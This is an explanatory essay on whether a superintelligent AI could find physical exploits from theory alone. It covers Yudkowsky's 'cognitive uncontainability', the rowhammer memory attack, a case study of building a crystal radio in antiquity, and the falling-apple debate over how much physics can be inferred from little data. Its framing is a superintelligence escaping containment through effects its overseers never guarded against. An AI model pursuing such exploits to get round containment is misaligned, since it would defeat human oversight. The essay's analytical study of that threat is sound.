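# Can an intelligent agent discover physical exploits from first principles, and how much does it need to know the theory?

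## What is a physical exploit, and what do people disagree about?

A physical exploit is a use of physical law to produce an effect that the people who designed or guard a system did not foresee. The term comes from computer security, where an exploit makes a program do something its authors meant to prevent. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in physical exploits because a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive work, might find some that nobody has thought to guard against. They disagree about how it would do so. Some expect it to find them by reasoning from theory and existing records, while others think it would first need to run experiments, draw on a large body of human knowledge, and fail many times.

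### The air conditioner

In the best-known example, from *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool their house. They could understand a proposal to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. They would not understand a sketch of an air conditioner without a demonstration or explanation, and even if the sketch were correct in every detail, they would not expect the device to produce cold air. Other versions use the tenth or thirteenth century, but the date hardly matters as long as it is before anyone understood how pressure, boiling and heat are related.

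The reader needs two facts about fluids. First, a liquid absorbs heat as it evaporates, because its molecules need energy to break away from their neighbours. This is why wet skin feels cold. Second, a liquid's boiling point rises with pressure, which is why water boils below 100 °C on a mountain. An engineer can therefore make a fluid boil or condense at a given temperature by setting the pressure. R-134a, a common refrigerant, boils at about 5 °C under three and a half atmospheres and at about 40 °C under ten.

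An air conditioner sends such a fluid round a closed loop, which Penn State's *How Air Conditioners Work* divides into four stages:

1. Cold liquid refrigerant at low pressure enters a coil inside the house. The room air is warm enough to boil it, and the boiling draws heat out of the air.
2. A compressor squeezes the resulting gas, which raises both its pressure and its temperature.
3. The hot gas flows through a second coil, outdoors. There it gives up heat to the outside air and condenses into a liquid, still at high pressure.
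4. The liquid passes through a small opening into a stretch of pipe at low pressure. It cools sharply and returns to the indoor coil.

Compression makes the refrigerant hotter than the outside air. BCcampus' *Mechanical Cooling* explains that the refrigerant can't lose heat outdoors otherwise, because heat flows unaided only from a hotter body to a colder one. Without this theory, someone trying to cool a room would have little reason to start by heating something. The machine moves heat out of the room, and the heat it releases outdoors equals the heat it took from the room plus the work the compressor did.

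### Strong uncontainability

Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain when other people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, or predict sharply what it can and cannot do. An agent can be uncontainable just by being smarter. A novice cannot foresee the moves of a strong chess program, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. But the novice knows the rules, and after the game a teacher can show why each move worked without introducing any new ones.

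An agent is strongly uncontainable when it uses facts we lack, so that we would not recognise its plan as workable even if someone showed it to us. We can distinguish this from mere cleverness by asking whether someone shown the whole plan could check it. A critic can check a clever chess plan against the rules, even if slowly. The eleventh-century householder could study the blueprint for years without being able to tell that it would work, because checking it requires a premise they don't have.

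How often this situation arises in the real world depends on the domain. According to the short entry *Rich domain*, a domain is rich when both the space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and the known mechanics do not let us easily place firm limits on what can happen. Noughts and crosses, as a pure game, is small enough for a person to master completely. But a computer that plays it is also a physical object, and Yudkowsky points out that the game's narrowness offers no protection if the machine can affect the world in some other way, such as by using its circuits as a radio transmitter.

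History gives one reason to think that physics in general still has rules we don't know. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people in the twentieth but could not have anticipated their methods, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know all the rules. But some parts of nature seem well understood. Chemists know enough about reactions to say that no mixture of ordinary, non-radioactive reagents will turn lead into gold, however clever the person mixing them. The apparent absence of alien visitors is weaker evidence that physics allows no easy way to travel faster than light, since an older civilisation would probably have found one and arrived by now.

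The comparison between centuries does not clearly show the power of intelligence. If brains did not change, the air conditioner came from accumulated observation, better instruments, better metalwork and a long argument about what heat is, rather than from greater intelligence. The thought experiment establishes that an agent with knowledge can baffle an agent without it. Most of the disagreement is about how an agent gets knowledge that nobody else has, which the thought experiment leaves open.

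In his later *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky uses the air conditioner mainly as an analogy for manipulating human minds, which people understand far less well than refrigeration. Whether an agent could discover physical exploits is therefore a separate question from how much the case for catastrophic risk depends on surprises in physics.

### Three kinds of ignorance

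Some exploits rely only on known physics. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed that a program could corrupt data in a computer's memory chips just by reading other data stored nearby, because the storage cells were so close together that they disturbed one another electrically. They produced these errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, which came from three major manufacturers.

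A person can lack three kinds of knowledge. A *missing law* is a basic regularity of nature that the person doesn't know. A *missing consequence* is something that follows from laws they already know but that they haven't worked out. A *missing measurement* is a particular fact that can't be derived from laws alone, such as the impurities in a piece of metal. More thought can in principle supply a missing consequence, but it can supply a missing measurement only if somebody has already recorded the fact or good evidence of it. A missing law is harder to classify, because a reasoner might guess it from other people's observations but would then need some way to tell the right guess from competing ones.

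The label depends on what the person looking at the machine already knows. For the eleventh-century householder, the air conditioner is a case of a missing law. They had surely noticed that wet skin cools in a breeze, which is a little of the evidence, but they knew nothing that connected boiling with pressure. A physicist who knows thermodynamics but has never heard of refrigeration, given the same blueprint, is missing only a consequence of laws they already know. To build the machine, the physicist would soon want measurements as well, beginning with the boiling points of the available fluids.

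The memory chips are a mixed case, because people had missed a consequence of known physics and also lacked measurements. Electrical interference between neighbouring components was already familiar. Kim and colleagues note that the industry had known of disturbance errors since the first commercial chip of this type, had designed against them, and had screened finished chips for them. Faulty chips reached customers anyway. One missed consequence was that, in the denser chips, ordinary software could set off the errors and so breach the barrier that keeps one program out of another's data. Much of the rest had to be measured, because which cells fail, and how easily, depends on small variations in manufacture that nobody can derive from the equations of electromagnetism. Kim and colleagues tested modules to find out, and every one they tested from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Even then they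 offered only hypotheses about exactly how charge escaped from the disturbed cells, because they had not analysed the chips at the level of individual devices.

The line between cleverness and strong uncontainability is unclear when people know the laws but have not worked out a consequence of them. A winning chess move is also a consequence of known rules. But people who knew every basic law of physics could still be surprised by a plan if its derivation from those laws were too long for any human to make or check. They would be in much the same position as the householder with the blueprint.

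### Ways of finding out

To reason from first principles is to start from basic laws and derive a conclusion without new measurements of the system in question. It sometimes works very well. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recalls that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one got to space. Tsiolkovsky's equation follows from the conservation of momentum:

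$$\Delta v = v_e \ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

Here Δv is the speed the rocket gains, v_e is the speed of its exhaust, and m₀ and m₁ are its masses before and after it burns its fuel. Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen would give a fast enough exhaust and that gunpowder would not. The same article credits Arthur C. Clarke with describing a worldwide relay of three communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, admits that it picked these successes to make a point and that a full list of failed attempts might look much worse. Tsiolkovsky's result also relied on experiments, because v_e depends on how much energy a fuel releases, and chemists had learned that by burning things and measuring the heat.

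Those measurements were part of Tsiolkovsky's prior knowledge, which means everything an agent knows before it observes or tests the system in question. Much prior knowledge is practical, such as how to make a pipe that does not leak or where to buy copper. A modern engineer stranded in antiquity and trying to build a crystal radio would soon find out how much of this knowledge they had relied on other people for. Language models, by contrast, start with a vast amount of knowledge from written text, so when one gives a correct physical answer, it can be hard to tell whether it derived the answer or remembered it.

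In an experiment, somebody deliberately arranges events and observes them to learn something, often which of several theories is right. Trial and error only requires trying variants and keeping what works, whether or not anyone can explain why it works. A tinkerer who knew no thermodynamics could in principle seal one fluid after another into a loop of pipe until some combination chilled a room, though nearly all the combinations would do nothing.

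Theory can also miss effects, because a calculation covers only what somebody thought to include. As a video on the Penn State page recounts, scientists believed they had found the perfect refrigerant in Freon, a family of chlorofluorocarbons. The chemicals worked as refrigerants but damaged the ozone layer. The theory of the refrigeration cycle was correct, yet it could not predict this damage because it does not cover the upper atmosphere.

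### The main positions

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that discovery takes both thought and observation, but they disagree about how far more thought can make up for fewer observations. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results, but hold that a good enough reasoner will often see that existing data already contain the answer. Einstein's general relativity accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so in their view careful people could have believed it without waiting for the eclipse observations of 1919. Yudkowsky has gone much further elsewhere, suggesting that a superintelligence could hypothesize general relativity from a few video frames of a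 falling apple. Others reply that intelligence cannot replace suitable observations. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called the belief that it can "thinkism" in *The Thinkism Fallacy*, and argued elsewhere on his blog, The Technium, that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions just by reading and thinking about all the existing literature. Periodic Labs, which has a stake in the matter because it builds automated laboratories, agreed in a launch statement that appears in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025): "Intelligence is necessary, but not sufficient." A third group thinks that how much thought can replace experiment depends on the field. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) asking what the "marginal returns to intelligence" are for each task, meaning how much being smarter helps and how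 soon. Amodei expects high returns in much of biology, but doubts that superintelligent particle physicists would do drastically better than today's without new accelerator data, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. The economist Benjamin Jones reached a similar conclusion with a formal model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In the model, superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, but might raise it only modestly in drug development, where experiments make up a large share of the work.

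Much of this disagreement depends on what people think is holding a field back. Those who think scientists have yet to work out many consequences of what they already know expect a great deal from a machine that only thinks, while those who think the main gap is in measurements expect little. Neither belief is easy to test in general, and few people have tried to test it one technology at a time. Epoch AI complains that the debate has examined in depth how capable AI systems may become but has hardly considered how difficult particular inventions are. It proposes picking a specific technology, stating what the AI workers can do and what equipment they control, and then estimating how long the job would take them. In July 2026 it knew of only one public example, Damon Binder's analysis of how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its supply of solar power.

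## Could a modern engineer have built a crystal radio in antiquity?

A crystal radio is a receiver with no battery or amplifier. All the energy in its sound comes from the radio wave, and its most important part is a lump of mineral with a wire resting on it. In *"Modern" physics introduced B. C. E.*, a thread on an online physics forum, Booda asked what physics a visitor could usefully teach people before the common era, and suggested that they could have built a crystal transmitter and receiver. This claim is easier to check than most of its kind because the receiver has so few parts. For each part, we can ask whether people in antiquity lacked the material, the skill to work it, or only the idea.

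### How the set works

A radio wave passing a long wire, the aerial, drives a small alternating voltage in it. The aerial picks up every station at once, so the set needs a way to favour one of them. A coil and a capacitor (two metal plates with an insulator between them) do this job. Charge flows from one plate to the other through the coil, overshoots, and flows back, at a natural rate of its own, much as a pendulum does. The rate is

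$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

where L is the inductance of the coil, a measure of how strongly it opposes changes in current, and C is the capacitance, the charge the plates hold per volt. With a coil of 200 microhenries and a capacitor of 125 picofarads, f comes to about 1 million cycles per second, or 1 MHz, which is in the medium-wave broadcast band. A signal near that frequency builds up in the circuit, and the others mostly drain away to earth.

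Neither the coil nor the capacitor needs precision machinery. 1632 Magazine's *How Crystal Radios Work*, which checks the plausibility of stories about modern Americans stranded in the 1630s, describes a coil of forty turns round an oatmeal box, using 52 feet (16 metres) of wire. With the turns about 1.5 mm apart, the standard formula for coils gives an inductance of a little over 200 microhenries. Two flat plates 12 cm square, held 1 mm apart in air, have a capacitance of about 127 picofarads, and the listener can tune the set by sliding one plate across the other.

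The voltage in this circuit swings between positive and negative a million times a second. No earphone can follow that, and the average is zero. The set therefore needs a detector, in this case a fine wire touching a crystal of galena, or lead sulfide. For small voltages the current through a contact is roughly

$$I = aV + bV^2$$

An ordinary resistor obeys Ohm's law, so b is zero and a wave of amplitude A produces no average current. Galena conducts better in one direction than the other, so b is not zero and the average current is bA²/2. A broadcaster makes A rise and fall with the sound, so the average current does too, and the earphone turns this slower variation into movements of a thin diaphragm. Because the output depends on the square of A, a signal with half the amplitude gives only a quarter of the output, which makes weak stations very hard to hear.

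### Which parts did antiquity have?

Galena would have been easy to get. Egyptians ground it for eye paint, and Greek and Roman smelters extracted lead and silver from it. But some pieces detect radio waves much better than others, and nobody can pick out a good one by eye.

Copper wire existed too. From the fourth century BCE, craftsmen in Greece and southern Italy who made gilded wreaths hammered their copper wire into shape or sometimes twisted it from strips. The better method is to pull the wire through ever smaller holes in a hard plate, called a drawplate. According to Topoi, a Berlin research group on the ancient world, some historians have denied that drawplates existed in antiquity, while others have identified surviving ones. Hammered wire would do for the coil and the aerial. Bare wire works in a coil as long as the turns don't touch, so a builder could wind it in grooves on a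 wooden cylinder or wrap it in thread soaked in beeswax.

The earphone is much harder. The early kind had a magnet, a coil and an iron diaphragm, and it needed many turns of very fine wire to respond to such tiny currents. Sensitive models had a resistance of 2,000 ohms or more, and 2,000 ohms takes about 230 metres of copper wire 0.05 millimetres thick. The same number of turns in wire ten times as thick would fill a hundred times the space. According to 1632 Magazine, any competent jeweller in 1633 could make a headset, but jewellers by then could draw wire. The amateur radio site N6CC recounts that soldiers in the Second World War built receivers out of scrap but had to take the earphones from wrecked tanks and aircraft.

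An earphone can be made without a magnet or fine wire by using a piezoelectric crystal, which changes shape slightly under a voltage. One of the best piezoelectric materials is Rochelle salt. *Piezoelectrics For Your Time Travel and Post-Apocalyptic Needs* dates its first preparation to 1675 and gives a recipe that uses washing soda and cream of tartar, a by-product of winemaking. The Romans had plenty of wine, and Egyptians dug natural soda out of dry lake beds. A crystal of this salt with gold leaf on two faces, glued to a thin diaphragm, would make an earphone. The ingredients were on sale in the ancient world, but nobody had a reason to combine them for this purpose.

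### The missing transmitter

Even a perfect receiver in antiquity would have picked up only the crackle of lightning, because nobody was transmitting. The simplest transmitter charges two pieces of metal until the air between them breaks down and a spark jumps across. The current surges back and forth in an aerial, which sends out a short, fading burst of radio waves. *What does a Spark Gap transmitter and crystal Radio do?* describes a design for the same fictional 1630s that sends a thousand bursts a second, each lasting a hundredth of a millisecond. The listener hears a buzz, which the transmitter's operator breaks up into dots and dashes.

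Historical transmitters used around 20,000 volts. PBS's *The Challenge* describes how scientists on an island, for a television challenge, took 12 volts from a car battery and raised the voltage with a home-made transformer. An ancient builder would have no battery, but could get a high voltage directly by rubbing glass or amber and store the charge in a Leyden jar, a glass jar with metal foil inside and out. A jar of 1,000 picofarads at 20,000 volts holds a fifth of a joule. A rubbing machine that supplied 20 microamperes would take a second to charge the jar each time, so the listener would hear separate clicks instead of a buzz, which is enough for a slow code. The jar would also oscillate at 1 MHz when discharged through a coil of 25 microhenries, matching the receiver above.

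### Four builders

Suppose that four people in Roman Alexandria each have enough money to hire smiths and glassblowers. They differ only in what they know.

A builder with neither theory nor a recipe might own galena, copper wire and cream of tartar for a lifetime without thinking to combine them. Trial and error would help little, because it offers almost no partial success to build on. A set with four good parts and one bad one is silent, and so is a flawless set with no transmitter. The hard part is getting a first click, after which the builder could keep the arrangement and vary the stone or the wire.

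The wartime soldiers were almost builders with only a recipe. Many used a razor blade in place of the crystal and a pencil lead in place of the wire, and they did well because broadcasters supplied the signal and they could salvage earphones from wrecks. In Alexandria, a modern recipe would fail because it calls for factory-made parts such as "hookup wire" and "headphones". Even with a recipe that started from ore and wine, a builder without the theory would struggle to fix a silent set. They could move the wire to another spot on the crystal, as the instructions recommend, but they would not know that doubling the gap between the capacitor plates halves the capacitance and raises the tuned frequency by about 40 per cent. They might spend weeks changing crystals when the fault was in the tuning.

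Someone who knows the theory of electromagnetism and circuits but has never heard of a crystal set could work out that a spark sends out waves. They could design the coil and capacitor, and they would see that the detector must disobey Ohm's law. But they couldn't tell from the equations of electromagnetism that galena would work, so they would have to test one mineral after another. They would still have two advantages over a tinkerer. They would know what property to look for, and they could test each stone separately with a steady current and a simple meter, without building a whole radio first.

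A modern engineer who knew both the theory and the recipe would know to use galena and could also find faults. The nearest thing to a real trial took place around 2000, when the physicist Jonathan Hare built a crystal set on the Italian island of Capraia for the BBC series *Rough Science*. According to Creative Science's *Making a Rough Science Short Wave Crystal Set Radio*, Hare wound the coil on a broom handle, made the capacitor from half a saucepan and a metal plate with a plastic bag between them, and touched a wire to a piece of galena. It took "hours and hours" to get the set working. When Hare's team heard nothing, they tried half the turns of the coil, then a quarter. The ground was too dry for a useful earth connection, so they ran a second long wire instead, which improved reception a lot.

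The set was meant to pick up a time signal from the BBC World Service but never did. Creative Science's *Rough Science* reports that it received Swiss Radio International and some German, French and Arabic stations, but that connecting the television crew's recording equipment detuned it and the stations vanished. Hare had to alter the coil and capacitor to catch a strong Italian station. These repairs aren't in a basic recipe, but they follow from knowing what the parts do. But Hare relied on modern wire, a ready-made earpiece and powerful transmitters built by other people.

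Theory also helps a builder improve a set that already works. After the Italian inventor Guglielmo Marconi sent signals 15 km in 1897, people tried to extend the range by raising the voltage and lengthening the spark. In *Electrical oscillations and wireless telegraphy*, the German physicist Ferdinand Braun (1909) explains why the results were disappointing. Measurements from 1891 had shown that a longer spark made the oscillation die away faster. With a tiny gap, each swing was about 77 per cent as high as the one before, and with a gap of 5 mm only about 67 per cent. Braun concluded that the spark was consuming the energy, so he moved the spark out of the aerial into a separate circuit of Leyden jars, which drove the aerial through a coil. He still ran long-distance tests in case he had overlooked something.

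An engineer in Alexandria could start from what Braun found. Pickard (1919), in *How I Invented the Crystal Detector*, recalls that in 1879 David Hughes detected sparks up to 1,500 feet (about 450 metres) away with a loose carbon contact wired directly to a telephone earpiece. A demonstration over a similar distance seems achievable in antiquity, perhaps after a few years of work on wire, salt crystals and glass. This is a guess, because Hughes had a battery for the transmitter and a factory-made telephone, and Hare had the advantages already mentioned.

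### How people really found it

The engineer's recipe took a long time to develop, and little of it came from deduction. In 1865, James Clerk Maxwell published the theory that predicts radio waves. Heinrich Hertz detected them in 1888 and, according to SPARK Museum's *Heart of Stone*, thought them "of no use whatsoever".

Braun found the crystal effect while studying how minerals conduct electricity. According to *Ferdinand Braun. A Pioneer in Wireless Technology and Electronics* (2012), he reported in a paper submitted in November 1874 that the resistance of metal sulfides depended on the direction, strength and duration of the current. He could not explain this, but he ruled out causes such as heating by showing that the effect appeared within a five-hundredth of a second. When he took up radio in 1898, he tried the crystals as detectors and they worked, but no better than the coherer,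 a tube of metal filings that clump together and conduct when a wave arrives. He saw their usefulness only in 1901, after operators had begun to listen to signals instead of recording them on paper tape.

Jagadish Chandra Bose began detecting very short radio waves with galena in Calcutta in the 1890s, though his device may have responded to warming rather than to the direction of the current. He applied for an American patent in 1901, according to the Computer History Museum's *1901*.

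The engineer Greenleaf Whittier Pickard discovered the effect by accident. On 29 May 1902 he was listening to a ship through a detector made of sewing needles laid across carbon blocks. Annoyed by the hiss from its batteries, he meant to disconnect two of the three cells but disconnected all three. The signal continued, fainter but clearer, and the radio wave alone was powering the earphone. Pickard and the other practical workers had assumed that the received energy was far too small for this, but nobody had measured it. He then tested several thousand materials, of which about 250 worked, and tried those in pairs, some 31,250 combinations by his count. An old belief from the coherer, that the contact must be extremely light, also slowed him down. He was surprised to find that many minerals worked best under firm pressure.

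The explanation came decades later. In 1931, the year the physicist Wolfgang Pauli called semiconductors "a filthy mess", Alan Wilson used quantum mechanics to show that their odd behaviour came from impurity atoms. Wilson's account of the one-way contact a year later was wrong. Computer History Museum's *1931* credits the first satisfactory ones to Boris Davydov, Nevill Mott and Walter Schottky, working separately in 1938. Electrons gather at the surface of the semiconductor and create a barrier that is easier to cross in one direction than the other. In the simplest version of the theory, the current is

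$$I = I_0\left(e^{qV/kT} - 1\right)$$

where q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and I₀ is the small current that leaks backwards. For small voltages, the V² term in this curve is the b of the earlier formula. By 1938, valve receivers had largely replaced crystal sets.

Physicists lacked different knowledge at different points in those 64 years. In 1874 they lacked the underlying law, because quantum mechanics did not exist. From the mid-1920s they had the law, but several good theorists needed about twelve years to work out how it explained the crystal's behavior, with at least one wrong attempt along the way. Throughout, they also lacked measurements of the impurities and surface flaws that affect how well a lump of galena works, which differ from one lump to the next. Radio operators didn't need any of this knowledge, because they could probe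 the crystal until they heard something.

### What the engineer inherits

Kevin Kelly draws a hopeful lesson from cases like this in The Technium's *Anachronistic Science*. He argues that the Greeks had the materials for thousands of devices they never made, so there must be devices that people today could make from existing materials if they knew how. As evidence, he cites *Rough Science*, whose tools he says were sometimes no better than a rich Greek could have bought. This overstates the similarity, because the programme also used a car battery and a plastic bag. His general point still holds, because although wire and high voltage would have taken the Alexandrian engineer a great deal of work, a lack of materials alone does not explain why nobody in antiquity built a radio.

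Kelly adds that knowing a thing can work is "worth at least 100 IQ points". The figure is a joke, but the advantage is real, so the stranded engineer is a poor model of a discoverer. The engineer already knows that a radio is possible, that galena is worth trying, and that hours of silence probably mean a bad contact. Other people had to discover all of this, much of it through failed experiments.

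Yudkowsky's thought experiment *Archimedes's Chronophone* takes this inheritance away. A modern person speaks to Archimedes through a device that transmits the results of their thinking strategies instead of their words. Someone who recited the plan of a crystal set would be using the strategy of repeating what the experts of their own time accept, so Archimedes would presumably hear something that Greek experts already accepted. To send anything new, the speaker would need a way of thinking that could have led Archimedes to it from what he knew.

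A superintelligence looking for an unknown physical exploit would be in a similar position, but with far better records than Archimedes had. The history of radio suggests how much such records could help. By the end of 1874, a reader could in principle have combined Maxwell's theory with Braun's measurements and designed a crystal receiver about 25 years early, by thought alone. But the reader could not have derived galena's behaviour without measurements, because the laws that explain it were not discovered until about fifty years later.

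## How much physics can be inferred from a few observations?

Someone reading Maxwell and Braun at the end of 1874 could draw on decades of other people's experiments. The reasoners in Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* have far less to work with. They live on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, timed so that people on Earth see one change about every second. The flickering stops after a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, where a bit is a choice between two possibilities, here bright or dim.

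The bits come in groups of 32, and the sequence almost repeats every 512 groups, so people arrange it as a grid. After years of work, two explanations remain: the grid is either a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a pattern that develops by simple rules from cell to cell. To guard against theories tailored to the data, people show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well their theories predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits discredit the leading automaton theories. After a third grid, people have to make a major change to the physics they inferred. From the fifth onwards, the grids look almost exactly as people expect. The senders turn out to be rather slow-witted beings who are running our universe as a simulation, and humanity eventually outwits them.

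Yudkowsky wants to show how much patient reasoners could learn from little data, but his reasoners still need new data. After a decade of thought they have two rival theories, and they can decide between them almost at once when the second grid arrives. Before they act in the senders' world, they also read a handful of its physics papers and trick its laboratories into making molecules for them.

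In the middle of the story, Yudkowsky makes the claim that people argue about. He says that a Bayesian superintelligence with a webcam would have invented general relativity, Einstein's theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. Relativity would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the superintelligence would be directly considering it. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it saw how a blade of grass bends.

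On a weak reading, the machine considers relativity one of many theories worth testing. On a strong reading, it has enough reason to believe relativity to act on it. Yudkowsky's essay *Changing the Definition of Science* supports the weak reading. In it, a superintelligence sees that the distance an object falls grows as the square of the time, and generalises this into Newton's laws. It dislikes that Newton's gravity acts instantly across empty space, so it looks for a theory in which influences travel at a limited speed and concludes that general relativity "might be worth testing".

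The best-known reply is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It argues against something closer to the strong reading, because even a monkey at a typewriter could produce the right equations, so what matters is whether the knowledge could be used to achieve anything. Someone looking for physical exploits also needs knowledge they can use, so the strong reading matters here too.

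### Counting evidence in bits

A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it by Bayes' rule when data arrive. For two hypotheses A and B and data D, the rule is

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The last fraction is the odds before the data. The fraction before it compares how probable each hypothesis made the data. If A made the data twice as probable as B did, the odds on A double, and the reasoner has gained one bit of evidence for A. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky calculates that picking the right theory from 100 million equally likely candidates takes about 27 bits, because 2²⁷ is about 134 million. A test worth only 20 bits would leave about a hundred candidates. Someone might still name the right one by luck, as several of his commenters objected, but would have no good reason to be confident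 in it.

The candidates need some probability before any data arrive. A *simplicity prior* gives a hypothesis more initial probability the shorter its description is, usually by halving the probability for each extra bit. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies this idea to every possible computer program. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out, the initial weight of a string of bits x is

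$$\lambda_U(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the shortest programs p that make a chosen computer U print something starting with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. In the programming language Python, a program that prints zeros for ever takes two short lines. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones takes several more. Someone who has seen ten zeros should therefore expect another zero, at least if they measure length in Python.

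A theorem in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) limits the total error of this method. If some 1,000-bit program generates everything the reasoner sees, the probabilities that the reasoner gives to wrong answers, added up over an endless sequence of predictions, come to at most the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 693. So there can be fewer than 1,400 predictions in which it gives the right answer less than a 50% chance. The theorem covers only predictions of the next observation. If several theories predict the same frames of a video, a reasoner can predict every frame and still not know which theory is true.

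Yudkowsky accepts that data limit inference, since each new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. Suppose that hypotheses holding a share p of the probability predict a 1 and the rest predict a 0. A 1 comes up with probability p and eliminates 1 − p, while a 0 comes up with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. On average, a bit eliminates 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half. A surprising bit can eliminate more, but nobody can count on that in advance. Yudkowsky argues that this limit is extremely high. Twenty perfectly chosen bits would narrow a million equally likely candidates to about one.

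But the bits have to distinguish between the theories being compared. Suppose theory A takes 200 more bits to describe than theory B. The simplicity prior then gives A odds of 1 to 2²⁰⁰ relative to B, or about 1 to 10⁶⁰, and A needs 200 bits of evidence in its favour to become as probable as B. If each observation is 1 per cent more probable under A than under B, it supplies about 0.014 bits, so the reasoner needs about 14,000 independent observations. If every observation is equally probable under both theories, no amount of data will change the odds.

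No real machine can carry out Solomonoff induction in full. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a simple version of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit that the method considers no more than 50 per cent likely. A computer can generate this sequence, but the method never learns to predict it. Yudkowsky agrees that the ideal is out of reach and uses it only to mark the limit. That does not show that a real superintelligence would get close to the limit, and the falling-apple example has problems even at the limit.

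### What the frames contain

A webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, holds about 7.4 million bits. Defenders of Yudkowsky's claim estimate that a program for general relativity would take a few thousand bits. A single frame would therefore hold more than enough data if it didn't matter what the bits recorded.

Most of these bits are redundant, though. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records hardly more information than a toy camera in the same dark room. The reasoner can learn a great deal from the first few frames of an apple. Parts of the red patch shift together, and as the apple turns, details vanish at one edge while others appear at the opposite edge, which suggests a solid, three-dimensional object. Later frames quickly become less informative, and after twenty frames of steady acceleration, the twenty-first adds very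 little.

Three frames are also the fewest from which anyone could calculate an acceleration. If the apple is at heights x₀, x₁ and x₂ in frames separated by a time Δt, then

$$a = \frac{x_2 - 2x_1 + x_0}{\Delta t^2}$$

Any three positions fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the reasoner needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. It measures the acceleration in pixels per frame squared, and can't convert this to metres per second squared without knowing the apple's size and the camera's frame rate.

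Telling Einstein's gravity from Newton's is far harder. After falling half a metre, an apple moves at about 3 metres per second. Corrections that depend on its speed v are of the order of v²/c², or about 10⁻¹⁶, where c is the speed of light. Corrections that depend on the depth of the Earth's gravitational field are of the order of GM/Rc², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where G is the gravitational constant and M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. Over half a metre, the larger correction shifts the apple by about 0.35 nanometres. If an image covers a metre of height with 1,000 rows of pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, so the shift is about a three-millionth of a pixel.

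A machine could try to average over many falls. If a measurement has a random error of typical size σ and the predictions of two theories differ by δ, the measurement gives on average about δ²/(2σ² ln 2) bits in favour of the true theory. If the machine can locate the apple to a hundredth of a pixel, each fall gives less than a billionth of a bit, so collecting 200 bits would take over 200 billion falls, or about 7,000 years at one fall a second. Even this estimate assumes that the machine already knows exactly how strong Newtonian gravity should be at that spot. Otherwise it would attribute the extra 7 parts in 10 billion to slightly stronger gravity and learn next to nothing about relativity.

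### Newton's gravity is out of reach too

The frames don't even establish Newton's law that all masses attract one another. Two apples of different mass fall side by side at the same rate and do not visibly approach each other. titotal says that to someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against attraction between masses.

The attraction between the apples is there, but it is tiny. For two apples of 0.1 kg whose centres are half a metre apart, Newton's law gives a force of

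$$F = \frac{Gm^2}{r^2} = \frac{6.67\times10^{-11}\times 0.1^2}{0.5^2} \approx 2.7\times10^{-12}\ \text{newtons}$$

Dividing by the mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post uses about 2 × 10⁻¹², which is the figure for the force. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres, not the tenth of a nanometre that titotal gives, and in empty space the apples would collide after about 30 hours instead of five days. The webcam still couldn't detect the movement, because 1.3 nanometres is about a millionth of a pixel. titotal puts the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the attraction between the apples. Averaging over many videos might not remove the effect of the wind, since neighbouring apples change the flow of air around each other and the air may push them together.

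In 1798, Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built equipment to measure the gravitational attraction between two objects in a laboratory. He hung a rod with a small lead ball at each end from a thin wire, placed lead balls of about 160 kg near the small ones, and measured how far the wire twisted. He enclosed the apparatus to keep out draughts and moved the heavy balls from one side to the other to see the twist reverse. As titotal points out, nobody could do such an experiment by accident.

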